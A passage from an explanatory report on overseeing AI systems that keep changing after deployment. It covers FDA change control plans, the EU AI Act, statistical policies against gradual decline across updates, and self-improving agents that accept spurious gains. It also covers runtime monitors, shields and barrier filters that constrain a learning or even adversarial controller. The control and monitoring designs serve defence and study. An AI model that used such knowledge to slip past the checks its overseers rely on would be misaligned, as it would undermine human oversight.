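5. If the new version fails either requirement, the manufacturer records the failure and keeps the existing version in service.
6. If it passes, the manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users what has changed, documents the update and installs it. It does not need to send the FDA a new submission.
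7. It then monitors the new version in use.

In a variation on the scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer has to make a new submission before it can advertise this ability. The variation is useful because retraining often changes more than the developer intended.

### An update made under a plan

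Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024, together with a change control plan. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When that information is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

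*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 detected the disease in 44.6% of the 83, compared with 41.0% for version 1, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the other patients, up from 86.6%. The published figures imply that the versions disagreed about ten patients and that version 2 was right about eight. The plan had set a margin of 10 percentage points for each measure, and the results ruled out a loss that large.

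The margin was so wide that version 2 would have counted as no worse than version 1 even with a true detection rate just above 31%, which would have meant missing about a quarter of the patients whom version 1 detects. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues explain that the company derived the margin from the uncertainty in version 1's own results. By that logic, a less precise original study would justify a looser test for every later version.

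The study that supported version 1's authorisation had used the same 300 patients. None of them appeared in the training data, and using the same patients makes the comparison between versions more precise. But the company already knew how version 1 had performed on them, and a test set becomes less independent each time developers see results from it. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will guard against this when they reuse test data. The company made one planned change, so the effect was probably small, but it would matter more by the tenth version if the company kept testing on the same patients.

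### How many devices have plans

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked for such plans among the AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found one for 43 of the 794 devices, or 5.4% (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The earliest plan dated from the third quarter of 2023. Dabek and colleagues call the low number a possible "missed opportunity" and conclude that manufacturers face as yet unidentified barriers.

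One plausible barrier is that a manufacturer has to know, before its first sale, what it will want to change and how it will test those changes. Some companies may also not need a plan, because minor changes do not require a new submission.

None of these devices is likely to learn in the full sense while in operation. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices on the market were all locked. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, writes more cautiously that most authorised devices use fixed algorithms, and treats adaptive ones as a test the FDA's system has yet to face. By June 2026 the agency had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), and apparently none used generative AI.

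Whether the FDA has authorised a device that keeps learning after deployment depends partly on what counts as learning. The iLet insulin pump, which the FDA cleared in 2023, starts with the user's body weight and then keeps adjusting its doses to that person's glucose readings. Like the X-15's adaptive controller, it follows a rule that engineers fixed beforehand. There is no public record of the FDA authorising a neural network that updates its own weights while in use on a hospital ward.

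### The European Union's rules

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act deals with changing systems in every field that it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems are either products that already need an outside assessment under other EU laws, including many medical devices, or systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) must put it through a conformity assessment. This is a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight.

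Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. A hospital or other user that makes such a modification takes on a provider's legal duties.

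Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn in use, or to its performance, is not a substantial modification and does not require reassessment if the provider determined the change at the time of the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain the technical measures that will keep the system in compliance. Ordinary versioned updates can also avoid reassessment, because the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) excludes retraining that the provider planned in the initial assessment.

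The Act gives much less detail than the FDA about how specific a planned change must be. For example, it does not require a separate protocol with pass marks for each change. It also does not draw technical distinctions between kinds of change. Afdideh and colleagues point out that it has no definition separating fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular task) from other modifications. Future standards may fill some of these gaps.

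Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act addresses feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. A sepsis alarm could create one. Suppose it correctly flags a patient, doctors give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis. If the hospital's records count this as a false alarm, a model that learns from them will gradually learn to treat real warning signs as harmless. The Act requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and to deal with any loops that remain, but it leaves the method to them.

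Article 72 requires the provider to have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life after sale, and to use the data to check that the system still complies. This also applies to frozen models, so in principle it covers drift.

The Act originally applied these rules from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then both negotiated for those dates as fixed deadlines. The resulting amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the exact deadlines are in the amended Article 113.

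The amendment may also change which rules apply to medical devices. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) explains that the Commission can now limit particular requirements of the Act where the law on a type of product already gives equivalent protection. Device manufacturers therefore know roughly what their duties will be, but not yet all the details.

### Who judges a change, and when

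In both systems someone examines the planned changes before the first sale, and the manufacturer then tests each update itself. The systems differ mainly in who does the first examination. In the United States it is always the FDA. For most medical AI in Europe it is a notified body, an organisation, often a private company, that a national government has designated to assess products. For most uses in Annex III it is the provider, which carries out its own conformity assessment. A company that sells hiring software can therefore list its future changes, assess them itself and later make them without outside approval, though national authorities can investigate afterwards.

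For unplanned changes, an American manufacturer has to judge whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, while a European provider judges whether it affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. In both cases the company makes the first judgement, and a regulator learns of a mistake only through an inspection, a complaint or an accident.

European device manufacturers have to satisfy two sets of rules. Khan and Saeed stress that the Act supplements the EU's Medical Device Regulation without replacing it. A planned change that is exempt under Article 43(4) may still need a notified body's approval under device law, so the exemption may save a manufacturer less work than it appears to.

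### Can manufacturers check their own updates?

Critics can fairly object that a change control plan leaves the manufacturer to test its own product when it has a financial interest in the result. The team that developed Fibresolve's second version also ran the test that supported it. The FDA does not intend to re-examine changes made in line with the plan. If the manufacturer later submits another application, it only has to summarise them, a point Al-Faruque (2024) also highlights in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*.

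Manufacturers also produce most of the evidence for a device's original authorisation, but under a plan, no FDA reviewer reads the test results before the company releases a change. In exchange, the FDA fixes the test before anyone knows the outcome, and the company cannot later drop an inconvenient measure or lower the pass mark. The company must keep records that inspectors can demand, and its product could be taken off the market if it breaks the plan. Rost rates accountability under the FDA's system as strong, largely because the agency can order labelling changes and withdraw authorisation.

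This reply is convincing about the choice of test but less convincing about how the company runs it. The manufacturer still decides which cases have a usable right answer, and whether a failure had an unrelated cause and the test should be repeated. Outsiders have little chance of checking these decisions. Of the 43 plans that Dabek and colleagues found, 72% had public descriptions covering all four elements they looked for: the list of modifications, the protocol, the method of notifying users and the impact assessment. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits showing that submissions to the FDA often omit technical details needed to judge a model's reliability. Having an independent laboratory hold the test cases and report the score would remove much of the conflict of interest, but neither system requires this.

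### Is a broad plan a blank cheque?

A second worry is that a manufacturer could describe its future changes so loosely that the plan permits almost anything. The FDA's rules guard against this fairly well. A plan must list specific changes, tie each to a test and stay within the device's intended use. If the agency and the manufacturer cannot agree on a plan, the FDA may authorise the device on condition that the manufacturer withdraws the plan. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, an authorised plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses, or unrestricted model replacement." Only about one device in twenty has a plan, so there is also little sign that manufacturers are using plans to escape review on a large scale.

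A specific change can still be a big one, however, so a plan can cover more than small adjustments to a familiar model. Fibresolve's update added a neural network of a different type and three new inputs. It met the requirements because the company had named the change in advance and tested it as agreed.

The worry applies more strongly in Europe, at least for the uses in Annex III. The Act sets no explicit limit on the number or breadth of predetermined changes, and the provider usually assesses its own documentation. A hiring company might write that its model "will adapt to changes in the labour market" and argue that this covers whatever the model later learns. An authority could reply that the company has determined nothing in advance. That seems the better reading of Article 43(4), but no court has yet ruled on it.

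The FDA asks how often a manufacturer expects to update its device, but sets no maximum. A company with permission to retrain once a month could release 60 versions in five years without first showing the FDA the test results for any of them.

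## Testing a long series of updates

Each of those 60 versions could pass its own test, and the last could still be much worse than the first. The patient monitor, for example, detects 90% of unstable episodes and has a non-inferiority margin of two percentage points. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before it, the first update could lower detection to 88%, the second to 86% and the tenth to 70%, without any test giving a wrong result.

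Statisticians who study drug trials call this bio-creep. A company often only has to show that its new drug is not much worse than an existing one. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, the margin is typically set to preserve at least half of the existing drug's effect. If each of three successive new drugs preserves only half the effect of the one before it, the third has only an eighth of the original effect. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine prevention, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the trials that compared the original drug with a placebo.

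### Better on one measure, not much worse on the others

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same risk in medical software, where it is greater because developers can release updates quickly and easily. They call an update acceptable if it is non-inferior to its reference version on every measure and better on at least one. For a diagnostic test, the usual measures are sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears.

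Requiring an improvement somewhere looks like a good defence against gradual decline, but it isn't enough. Suppose the margin is 0.05. The first update loses 0.025 in sensitivity and gains 0.0125 in specificity, the second does the reverse, and later updates keep alternating. Each is acceptable compared with its predecessor. After ten updates, each measure has fallen five times and risen five times:

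5 × (−0.025) + 5 × 0.0125 = −0.0625

Both measures are now further below the original than the margin allows for a single update. The problem begins with the second update, which leaves both measures 0.0125 below the original. If the developer had compared that update with the original, it would have failed, because it is better on neither measure.

The rule also allows two versions to replace each other. If one has a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.80, and the other has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.82, a developer could switch between them forever and count every switch as an approved update.

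The decline can be unintentional. Feng and colleagues point out that a manufacturer might drop some inputs to make its software cheaper or simpler, or might repeatedly overfit its models to the training data.

### Errors from chance

Bio-creep can happen even when every test gives the right answer. Tests on a limited number of cases also make mistakes, and a long series gives them more opportunities. If every proposed update is unacceptable and each has an independent 5% chance of passing anyway, the chance that at least one of G updates passes is

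1 − (1 − 0.05)ᴳ

For 60 updates this is about 95%. Most developers propose better updates than that, but a small measured gain is still weak evidence of a real one. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, examined what happens when a developer accepts every update that raises the score on its validation data. Across five collections of datasets and tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better, or worse, on data held back for checking. Among updates with a measured gain of half a percentage point or less, the share was 38% to 64%. Among those with a gain above two points, it was at most 4%.

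Sunaryono's remedy is to choose the update using one part of the data, test it on another, and accept it only if the lower estimate of its gain exceeds a minimum. This reduced the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less. But the method applies to one update at a time and does not limit the number of mistakes over a product's life.

### Six approval policies

Feng and colleagues compared six policies. The two extremes are never updating and approving every update. A third policy compares each candidate with the latest approved version, and a fourth compares it with the original, both using an ordinary test with a 5% error rate. The remaining two compare each candidate with every version approved so far and also ration the chance of error.

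The first of these rationing policies limits the expected bad approval count, which is the average number of bad approvals the policy would make within a window of recent time steps. An approval is bad if the approved version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. In the simulations, the window was 15 steps and the limit was 0.2, or about one bad approval in every five windows.

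To stay within the limit, the policy sets a maximum probability of wrongly approving each candidate, which is that candidate's share of an error budget. The expected number of wrong approvals cannot exceed the sum of these shares, so the policy only has to keep the sum for the current window at or below 0.2. With one candidate per step and equal shares, each share would be roughly 0.013, and approval would require considerably stronger evidence than an ordinary 5% test.

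The policy compares a candidate with the earlier versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. It need not divide the candidate's share of the allowed chance of error among these comparisons. A bad candidate can be wrongly approved only if it passes the test against the earliest version compared with which it is unacceptable, and that test already limits the chance of a mistake to the candidate's share. A candidate that falls short can wait a few steps while more data arrive.

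Once a candidate's tests drop out of the window, its share returns to the budget. If the window were infinitely long, no share would ever return, and the policy would eventually have almost no budget left to approve candidates.

The second rationing policy also lets the developer earn budget. It controls bad approvals relative to the number of benchmarks. A benchmark is an approved version that has proved superior to the previous benchmark, with no margin allowed. Feng and colleagues reward benchmarks rather than approvals because a developer could otherwise earn budget by switching back and forth between two mutually acceptable versions.

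### What the simulations showed

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times with a margin of 0.05. In the first simulation, the candidates followed the alternating pattern of losses and gains described above. In the second, they improved for 15 steps and then alternately worsened and improved for ten steps at a time. In the third, the developer kept retraining one kind of model on a growing dataset. In the fourth, every candidate beat the current version by four percentage points on both measures. The table gives the highest expected number of bad approvals in any window, and sensitivity either at the end or averaged over the whole run. Specificity followed a similar pattern.

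| Policy | Steady decline: bad approvals | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: bad approvals | Rise and fall: final sensitivity | Growing data: average sensitivity | Large gains: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.00 | 0.788 | 0.00 | 0.697 | 0.574 | 0.682 |
| Approve everything | not reported | not reported | 15.00 | 0.711 | 0.922 | 0.790 |
| Compare with latest | 1.18 | 0.715 | 0.02 | 0.801 | 0.840 | 0.771 |
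| Compare with original | 0.06 | 0.779 | 6.30 | 0.749 | 0.845 | 0.779 |
| Limit bad approvals | 0.00 | 0.778 | 0.00 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| Limit them, reward benchmarks | 0.00 | 0.777 | 0.00 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.757 |

In the simulation of steady decline, the policy of comparing each update only with the latest version approved about nine updates on average, and sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715. Comparing with the original instead prevented most of that decline but did badly in the second simulation, where the original was so weak that almost any later version could beat it. As a result, the policy approved about 42 updates and lost much of the progress made in the first 15 steps.

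The FDA recommends comparing each version with both the original and the latest. That would have caught the failures in both simulations, but it can still let a system lose earlier gains. Suppose both measures start at 0.70 and good updates raise them to 0.80. Fourteen updates of the alternating kind would then lower both to 0.7125, yet each would pass when compared with its predecessor and the original. A comparison with the best earlier version would stop the decline at the second update.

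The stricter policies also delay good updates, so approving everything worked best when the candidates were good. On the growing dataset, all the updating policies ended with a sensitivity above 0.95, but the two rationing policies took longer to get there. Their sensitivity averaged 0.825 over the run, compared with 0.922 for approving everything, which means they missed sick patients whom an available better version would have flagged. How strict a policy should be therefore depends on how often the developer proposes bad updates, which a regulator may not know when it approves the plan.

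### What the guarantee assumes

The limit of 0.2 applies to one window. A developer that updates monthly for five years would go through four windows, so the policy could make as many as 0.8 bad approvals on average over that time. Feng and colleagues concede that none of their policies can control errors indefinitely without greatly slowing the approval of good updates. They suggest that human experts might do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

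The guarantee also assumes a stable population. In another simulation, patients changed over time so that the ranking of the versions kept changing. Candidates that were worse on average looked better at certain moments, and the policy approved some of them. Final sensitivity was 0.633, compared with 0.773 when the model was never updated. This is a serious limitation because drift is one of the main reasons for updating a model.

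Finally, the policy needs new cases at every step that represent current patients and have correct answers. Most of the simulations supplied at least 200 per step, and a hospital may struggle to find that many. Errors in the answers also make it easier for a bad update to pass. Drug trials have a similar problem when participants switch treatments, because the two groups then look more alike. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% switch, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from the intended 2.5% to 8–10%.

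If a model answers yes or no and a share r of the test labels is wrong at random, the measured difference in accuracy between two versions is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2r. With 10% of labels wrong, a loss of 6 percentage points is measured as 4.8, which falls inside a margin of 5. Poor-quality test data usually make an improvement harder to prove, but they make it easier for an update to appear no worse. Manufacturers can save money by having a language model judge which answers are right, but *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance sets no standard for validating such judges.

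### Using the same test data again

If a developer tests every update on the same labelled cases, keeping the changes that pass and dropping the ones that fail, its model may gradually fit the peculiarities of those cases. Developers are tempted to reuse cases because labelled ones are expensive. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduced a way to reuse a test set safely. It draws on differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any single case. Methods of this kind tend to need far more data than a typical medical study has.

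In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues, several of them from the FDA, looked for a method that works with smaller test sets. The developer learns only whether each update passed, so the results can lead to at most two different second proposals, four different third proposals, and so on. Over 15 updates, that makes 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible tests. Dividing a 10% chance of error equally among them protects against every strategy the developer could use, but allows each test only about a three-in-a-million chance of error, so even good updates often fail.

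The 2022 method uses the budget more efficiently by passing an approved update's share on to later tests. This is legitimate because the aim is to avoid even one mistake. If the approval was correct, it used none of the permitted risk, and if it was wrong, the mistake has already happened and saving the share cannot undo it.

One simulation started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse, and had a developer search for changes that happened to suit 100 reused test cases. The developer was told only "pass" or "fail", but this was not enough protection. When each test used the full 10% error rate, the procedure approved at least one inferior update in 75% of runs. It also indicated that the model's AUC (the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. The methods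 that divided the 10% error rate among the tests kept the rate of such mistakes to the intended 10%.

In a second simulation, an honest developer retrained on new data and proposed mostly good updates. Of 15 possible updates, the equal division approved two on average, simple recycling 4.5, and the best method 5.5. That method also accounts for how similar the updates are to a series the developer specified beforehand. The final models had an average AUC of 0.80 with this method and 0.75 with the equal division.

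A test set still becomes less useful as it is reused. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give a formula for the smallest true improvement that their own method for reusing test data can reliably detect. With a test set of 2,000 cases, eight candidates per round, a 5% lifetime chance of error, and versions that disagree on a tenth of the cases, that minimum is about 2.7 percentage points in the first round and about 6 in round 100, after three earlier approvals. They also prove that, for a broad class of rules, the threshold must grow at a similar rate for the rule to remain reliable.

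New test data avoid this problem, and a good simulator can produce them easily. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) tested AI agents that judge whether two drug products deliver their active substance to the body in the same way. They tested every proposed version on newly simulated studies in which the products differed. The error budget for update number r was proportional to 1/r², so the second update got a quarter as much as the first and the third got a ninth. These shares add up to a finite total even over an endless series of updates, which kept the chance of ever deploying a version with too high an error rate below 0.5%.

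The target was a false-claim rate of at most 5%. With no check, some versions reached 9.8%. Checking every update against the same simulated studies let through versions above 5% in a fifth of the runs. With new studies for each update, no deployed version exceeded 4.5% in the simulated conditions. In conditions that the validator had not simulated, the rate occasionally rose above 5%, to a maximum of 5.8%. As with simulated flight hours, the guarantee holds only to the extent that the simulator is realistic.

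### Can later improvements make up for bad updates?

Experiments with self-improving software complicate the case for strict testing. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, a language model proposed changes to a program that classifies land by its tree cover. The simplest policy accepted the candidate with the highest score in each round. With 2,000 test cases, this policy made 75 false promotions in 30 runs, nearly a fifth of the changes it accepted. The paper's stricter method made none, yet the final programs were almost equally good, with gains of 7.04 and 7.02 percentage points.

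*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) found something similar with language-model agents that rewrote their own prompts, memory and tools. It compared policies for accepting updates over 30 rounds, on three sets of tasks with two models. When a policy accepted every update that scored higher, 45.59% of the accepted updates were not real improvements. The paper's method, which limits the expected share of accepted updates that cause an unacceptable loss, reduced that figure to 2.78%. The average final gains were much closer, at 23.6 points for the simple policy and 24.8 for the paper's method. Of two stricter methods, one accepted no updates and the other accepted three in total.

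The policies differed much more in how far performance fell along the way. Under the simple policy, the largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 5.0 points, compared with 0.05 points under the stricter one. For a company that uses only the final version of a program, a temporary fall may not matter. A hospital uses every version on patients, so later improvements do not undo the harm from a bad one. Gao and colleagues' method would also need tighter settings in a hospital, since in their experiments they tolerated a loss of up to 10 percentage points per update and allowed up to 30% of accepted updates to exceed that limit.

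### When the test data change as well

Developers can avoid overusing a test set by replacing it as the patient population changes, but then successive scores are no longer comparable. Burgon and colleagues proposed measures of learning and potential that address this by separating changes in the model from changes in the difficulty of the data.

Easier test data can hide bio-creep. Suppose each update makes the model worse by 0.01 while each new test set is easier by 0.02. The reported score then rises by 0.01 each time, so after ten updates it is 0.10 higher even though every update made the model worse. Measuring learning would reveal the decline, because it would be −0.01 for each update.

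Burgon and colleagues' third measure, retention, depends on how quickly older test sets lose weight in the average. At the rate they chose, the most recent of four earlier test sets counts for about 46% of the average and the oldest for about 10%. A faster rate would suit a hospital whose current patients no longer resemble its former ones.

Three experiments tested the measures on chest X-rays, each with an initial model and four updates. Every version had 1,050 patients for training, 150 for tuning and 300 for testing, and half of them had the disease. The populations differed in the source of the images and the type of X-ray equipment. The researchers repeated each experiment 25 times.

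The first two experiments used the same gradual change of population and differed only in whether the researchers froze most of the model. In the unrestricted model, potential was highest when the second population first appeared, and learning closely followed potential. In the mostly frozen model, learning fell short of potential in every update. A developer who saw only that model's falling scores might have blamed them on forgetting.

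The third experiment moved more quickly through three populations. Potential and learning jumped at the first and third updates, when new populations arrived, and dropped at the second and fourth. The model scored best at the second update, where potential was lowest, which suggests that the score owed more to easier data than to improvement in the model. At the third update the score fell slightly but retention rose, meaning the model did better on earlier patients. A policy based only on the reported scores would have favoured the second update over the third.

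Burgon and colleagues set no pass marks for the three measures, and their paper does not represent FDA policy. A manufacturer that used retention to decide which updates to release would test every new version on its old test sets, so it would have to guard against fitting its models to them.

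## Limits enforced while the system runs

Tests cannot cover the versions that a drone produces as it retrains in flight, and even a strict series of tests occasionally misses a bad update. Engineers can contain both problems with runtime assurance, which adds a component that does not learn. This component checks each command from the learning controller just before the machine carries it out, and changes any command that would break a fixed limit.

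Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that engineers don't have to verify the component that enforces a limit again when the controller changes, and that verifying it gets no harder as the controller grows more complex. A regulator could therefore approve the limit once and let the controller keep learning within it. The FAA has raised this possibility for aircraft that learn in flight. ASTM International already publishes a standard on runtime assurance for unmanned aircraft.

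The approval would cover only the limit. A component that keeps a delivery drone out of restricted airspace will not help it find the right address. Hobbs and colleagues still want some independent confidence in the main controller. They also advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would be enough, because the extra component adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for an attacker.

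### Simplex

Simplex, a software design from the 1990s, puts three fixed parts around an advanced but unverified controller: a monitor, a switch and a simple backup controller. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous Systems* (2025), Simplex's inventors wanted to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment and to update control software while it was running. The design was therefore meant for software that changes, long before that software could learn. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), engineers certify the backup and the switching logic in advance and leave the advanced controller uncertified.

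The difficulty lies in deciding when to switch. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no braking can save it. The monitor must therefore step in while the backup can still succeed. For a car that can brake at a metres per second squared and is d metres from a wall, the highest safe speed is

v = √(2ad)

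With braking of 5 m/s² and 40 metres to go, that is 20 m/s. In this example the monitor needs only the formula. For more complicated machines, it can simulate the backup instead, and at each moment it does the following:

1. It takes the command that the learning controller proposes and predicts the machine's state one step later.
2. From that predicted state, it simulates the backup and checks whether the machine would reach a safe condition, such as a standstill, without crossing the limit.
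3. If the simulation succeeds, the switch lets the proposed command through. If it fails, the switch hands control to the backup at once.

If the machine starts in a state from which the backup works, every later step either leads to another state that has passed the check or uses the backup while it still works. The machine therefore never enters a state from which it cannot recover. This guarantee holds whatever the learning controller proposes, even if the controller retrains every second or an adversary trained it.

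The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the traditional version, in which the backup stays in charge permanently after the first switch. That is safe, but the operator loses the better controller because of one mistake. Phan and colleagues instead retrain the neural controller while the system runs and then let it take over again. They applied this design to a rover crossing a field of obstacles and to an artificial pancreas. If the monitor hands control back too readily, control may flip rapidly between the two controllers and wear out the machinery.

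A backup controller simple enough to verify can be hard to find, especially when several machines have to avoid one another. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that does not need a verified backup. The system checks each plan the backup produces, and if one fails, the machine follows the last plan that passed. In a case study with groups of F-16 fighters, neural networks served as both the main and backup controllers and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably did not collide. Both controllers could in principle go on learning, as long as the checker stayed fixed.

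### Shields

A shield applies the same idea to a system that chooses among a limited set of actions. It removes any action that could make failure unavoidable and lets the system choose among the rest.

Suppose a delivery robot uses one unit of charge each time it takes a step or waits a turn, and must never run out of charge away from its charger. The designer first marks every state in which the robot is away from the charger with no charge. The designer then marks every state from which all available actions lead to a marked state, and repeats this until there are no new states to mark. The resulting rule is that the robot must always have at least as many units of charge as there are steps to the charger.

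A robot with seven units of charge left, six steps from the charger, may turn back or wait. The shield blocks a step further away, because that would leave six units for a seven-step journey. The step would do no immediate harm, but the robot would then run out of charge before reaching the charger, whatever it did next. If something else moves, such as a forklift, the designer treats it as an opponent and marks every state from which it could force a collision.

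Shields are especially useful during reinforcement learning, when a system tries many bad actions to learn which ones to avoid. The usual alternative is to deduct points for unsafe behaviour, but Hobbs and colleagues object that the right deduction is hard to choose and does not guarantee safety. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues tested shields in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018) on simulated tasks that included driving a car, running a water tank and playing Pac-Man. The shielded learners obeyed the safety rules throughout training and often learned faster than the unshielded ones, which had to make unsafe mistakes before they learned to avoid them.

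The calculation becomes impractical for detailed models. Ten measurements with 100 possible values each give 10²⁰ combinations, too many to mark one by one, so designers apply shields to simplified versions of a task.

A learner can also come to depend on its shield. If the shield always turns the robot around in time, and training never penalises the blocked request, the robot has no incentive to learn to turn around by itself. An operator who later loosens or removes the shield would be relying on a controller that has never had to avoid danger without it. Hobbs and colleagues describe how best to combine such protection with training as an open research question.

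### Barrier functions

A control barrier function limits a machine gradually, without a sudden switch. The designer chooses a quantity h that measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the limit. The filter then enforces

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive rate constant. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and at zero it may not shrink at all.

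Suppose a robot is 2 m from a wall and must stay at least 0.5 m away. Its margin is

h = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 m

If the robot approaches at speed v, the margin changes at a rate of −v. With γ = 1 per second, the condition becomes

−v ≥ −1 × 1.5, so v ≤ 1.5 m/s

If the learned controller commands 3 m/s, the filter cuts the speed to 1.5 m/s. It would leave a command of 1 m/s unchanged. At 1 m from the wall the cap is 0.5 m/s, and at 0.6 m it is 0.1 m/s. If the controller always commands full speed, the margin after t seconds is 1.5e⁻ᵗ metres, which never reaches zero. The margin is about 0.55 m after one second and about 0.07 m after three.

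The rate constant determines how early the filter intervenes. With γ = 2 per second, the robot could start at the full 3 m/s but would have to slow down more sharply later. If a machine has several controls, many commands may be safe, and the filter calculates the one closest to what the controller requested.

The Robotarium, a laboratory with a fleet of small robots, lets researchers anywhere submit programs for the robots to run. Hobbs and colleagues explain that verifying every program would take the staff too long, so a barrier filter adjusts the commands from any program to prevent collisions. A self-modifying controller would pose much the same problem as these unverified programs.

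### Limits inside the learning process

Other methods put the limit into the learning process itself. In constrained reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward for doing its task and a separate cost for unwanted events, such as a car passing too close to a cyclist. The algorithm looks for the highest reward that satisfies

expected total cost ≤ d

where d is the limit set by the designer. One common method multiplies the cost by a price and subtracts it from the reward. The algorithm raises the price while the average cost is above d and lowers it when the cost is below.

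This limits an average, so a car with a limit of 0.1 collisions per journey could crash on every tenth journey and still comply. The price method also offers little protection during learning, because the system has to cause harm before the price rises far enough to deter it. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by keeping each update small enough that a mathematical bound on the resulting harm would apply. Their simulated robots stayed close to the limits while they learned, but the bound was only approximate in practice. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei gave simulated robots harder tasks among hazards. The 2017 method failed to stay within the limit, and the simpler price method did better. Learners without any constraint earned higher rewards by ignoring the hazards.

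Thomas, da Silva and colleagues took a statistical approach in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, 2019). The user defines the unwanted behaviour as a measurable quantity, sets a limit on it, and says how often the algorithm may return a solution that exceeds the limit, for example 5% of the time. The algorithm uses part of its data to choose a candidate and tests it on the rest. If the test cannot show with 95% confidence that the candidate respects the limit, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

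The need for confidence makes the test stricter than the limit itself. Suppose harm may occur in at most 10% of cases. One standard inequality adds a safety allowance to the observed rate:

allowance = √(ln(1/0.05) / 2n)

With n = 1,000 test cases, the allowance is 3.9 percentage points, so a candidate passes only if it causes harm in at most 6.1% of them. With 100 cases, the allowance is 12.2 points, and even a candidate that caused no harm would fail.

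In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the grades of 43,303 university students in Brazil from their entrance exams. Conventional methods tended to overestimate men's grades and underestimate women's. The new algorithm had to keep the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, and it did so with roughly the intended 95% reliability. In a second experiment, the algorithm adjusted insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes and had to avoid making low blood sugar more common. A conventional learning method sometimes recommended doses that made it more common. The new algorithm kept such mistakes within the chosen rate and returned no solution when it had too little data.

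The guarantee covers what the algorithm returns, not what happens during data collection. The approach works well when an existing, acceptable system supplies the data and stays in service until a replacement passes. A developer who runs the algorithm repeatedly must still divide the allowed chance of error among the runs.

A shield or barrier can stop a single dangerous action if its model of the machine is right. The method of Thomas and colleagues needs no such model, and it can address harms that are visible only across many actions. For example, a slightly low prediction for one female student breaks no rule, but bias can appear in the average over many students. A limit on the average still allows an occasional disaster, so a robot working near people also needs a limit on each command.

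### Ground-collision avoidance

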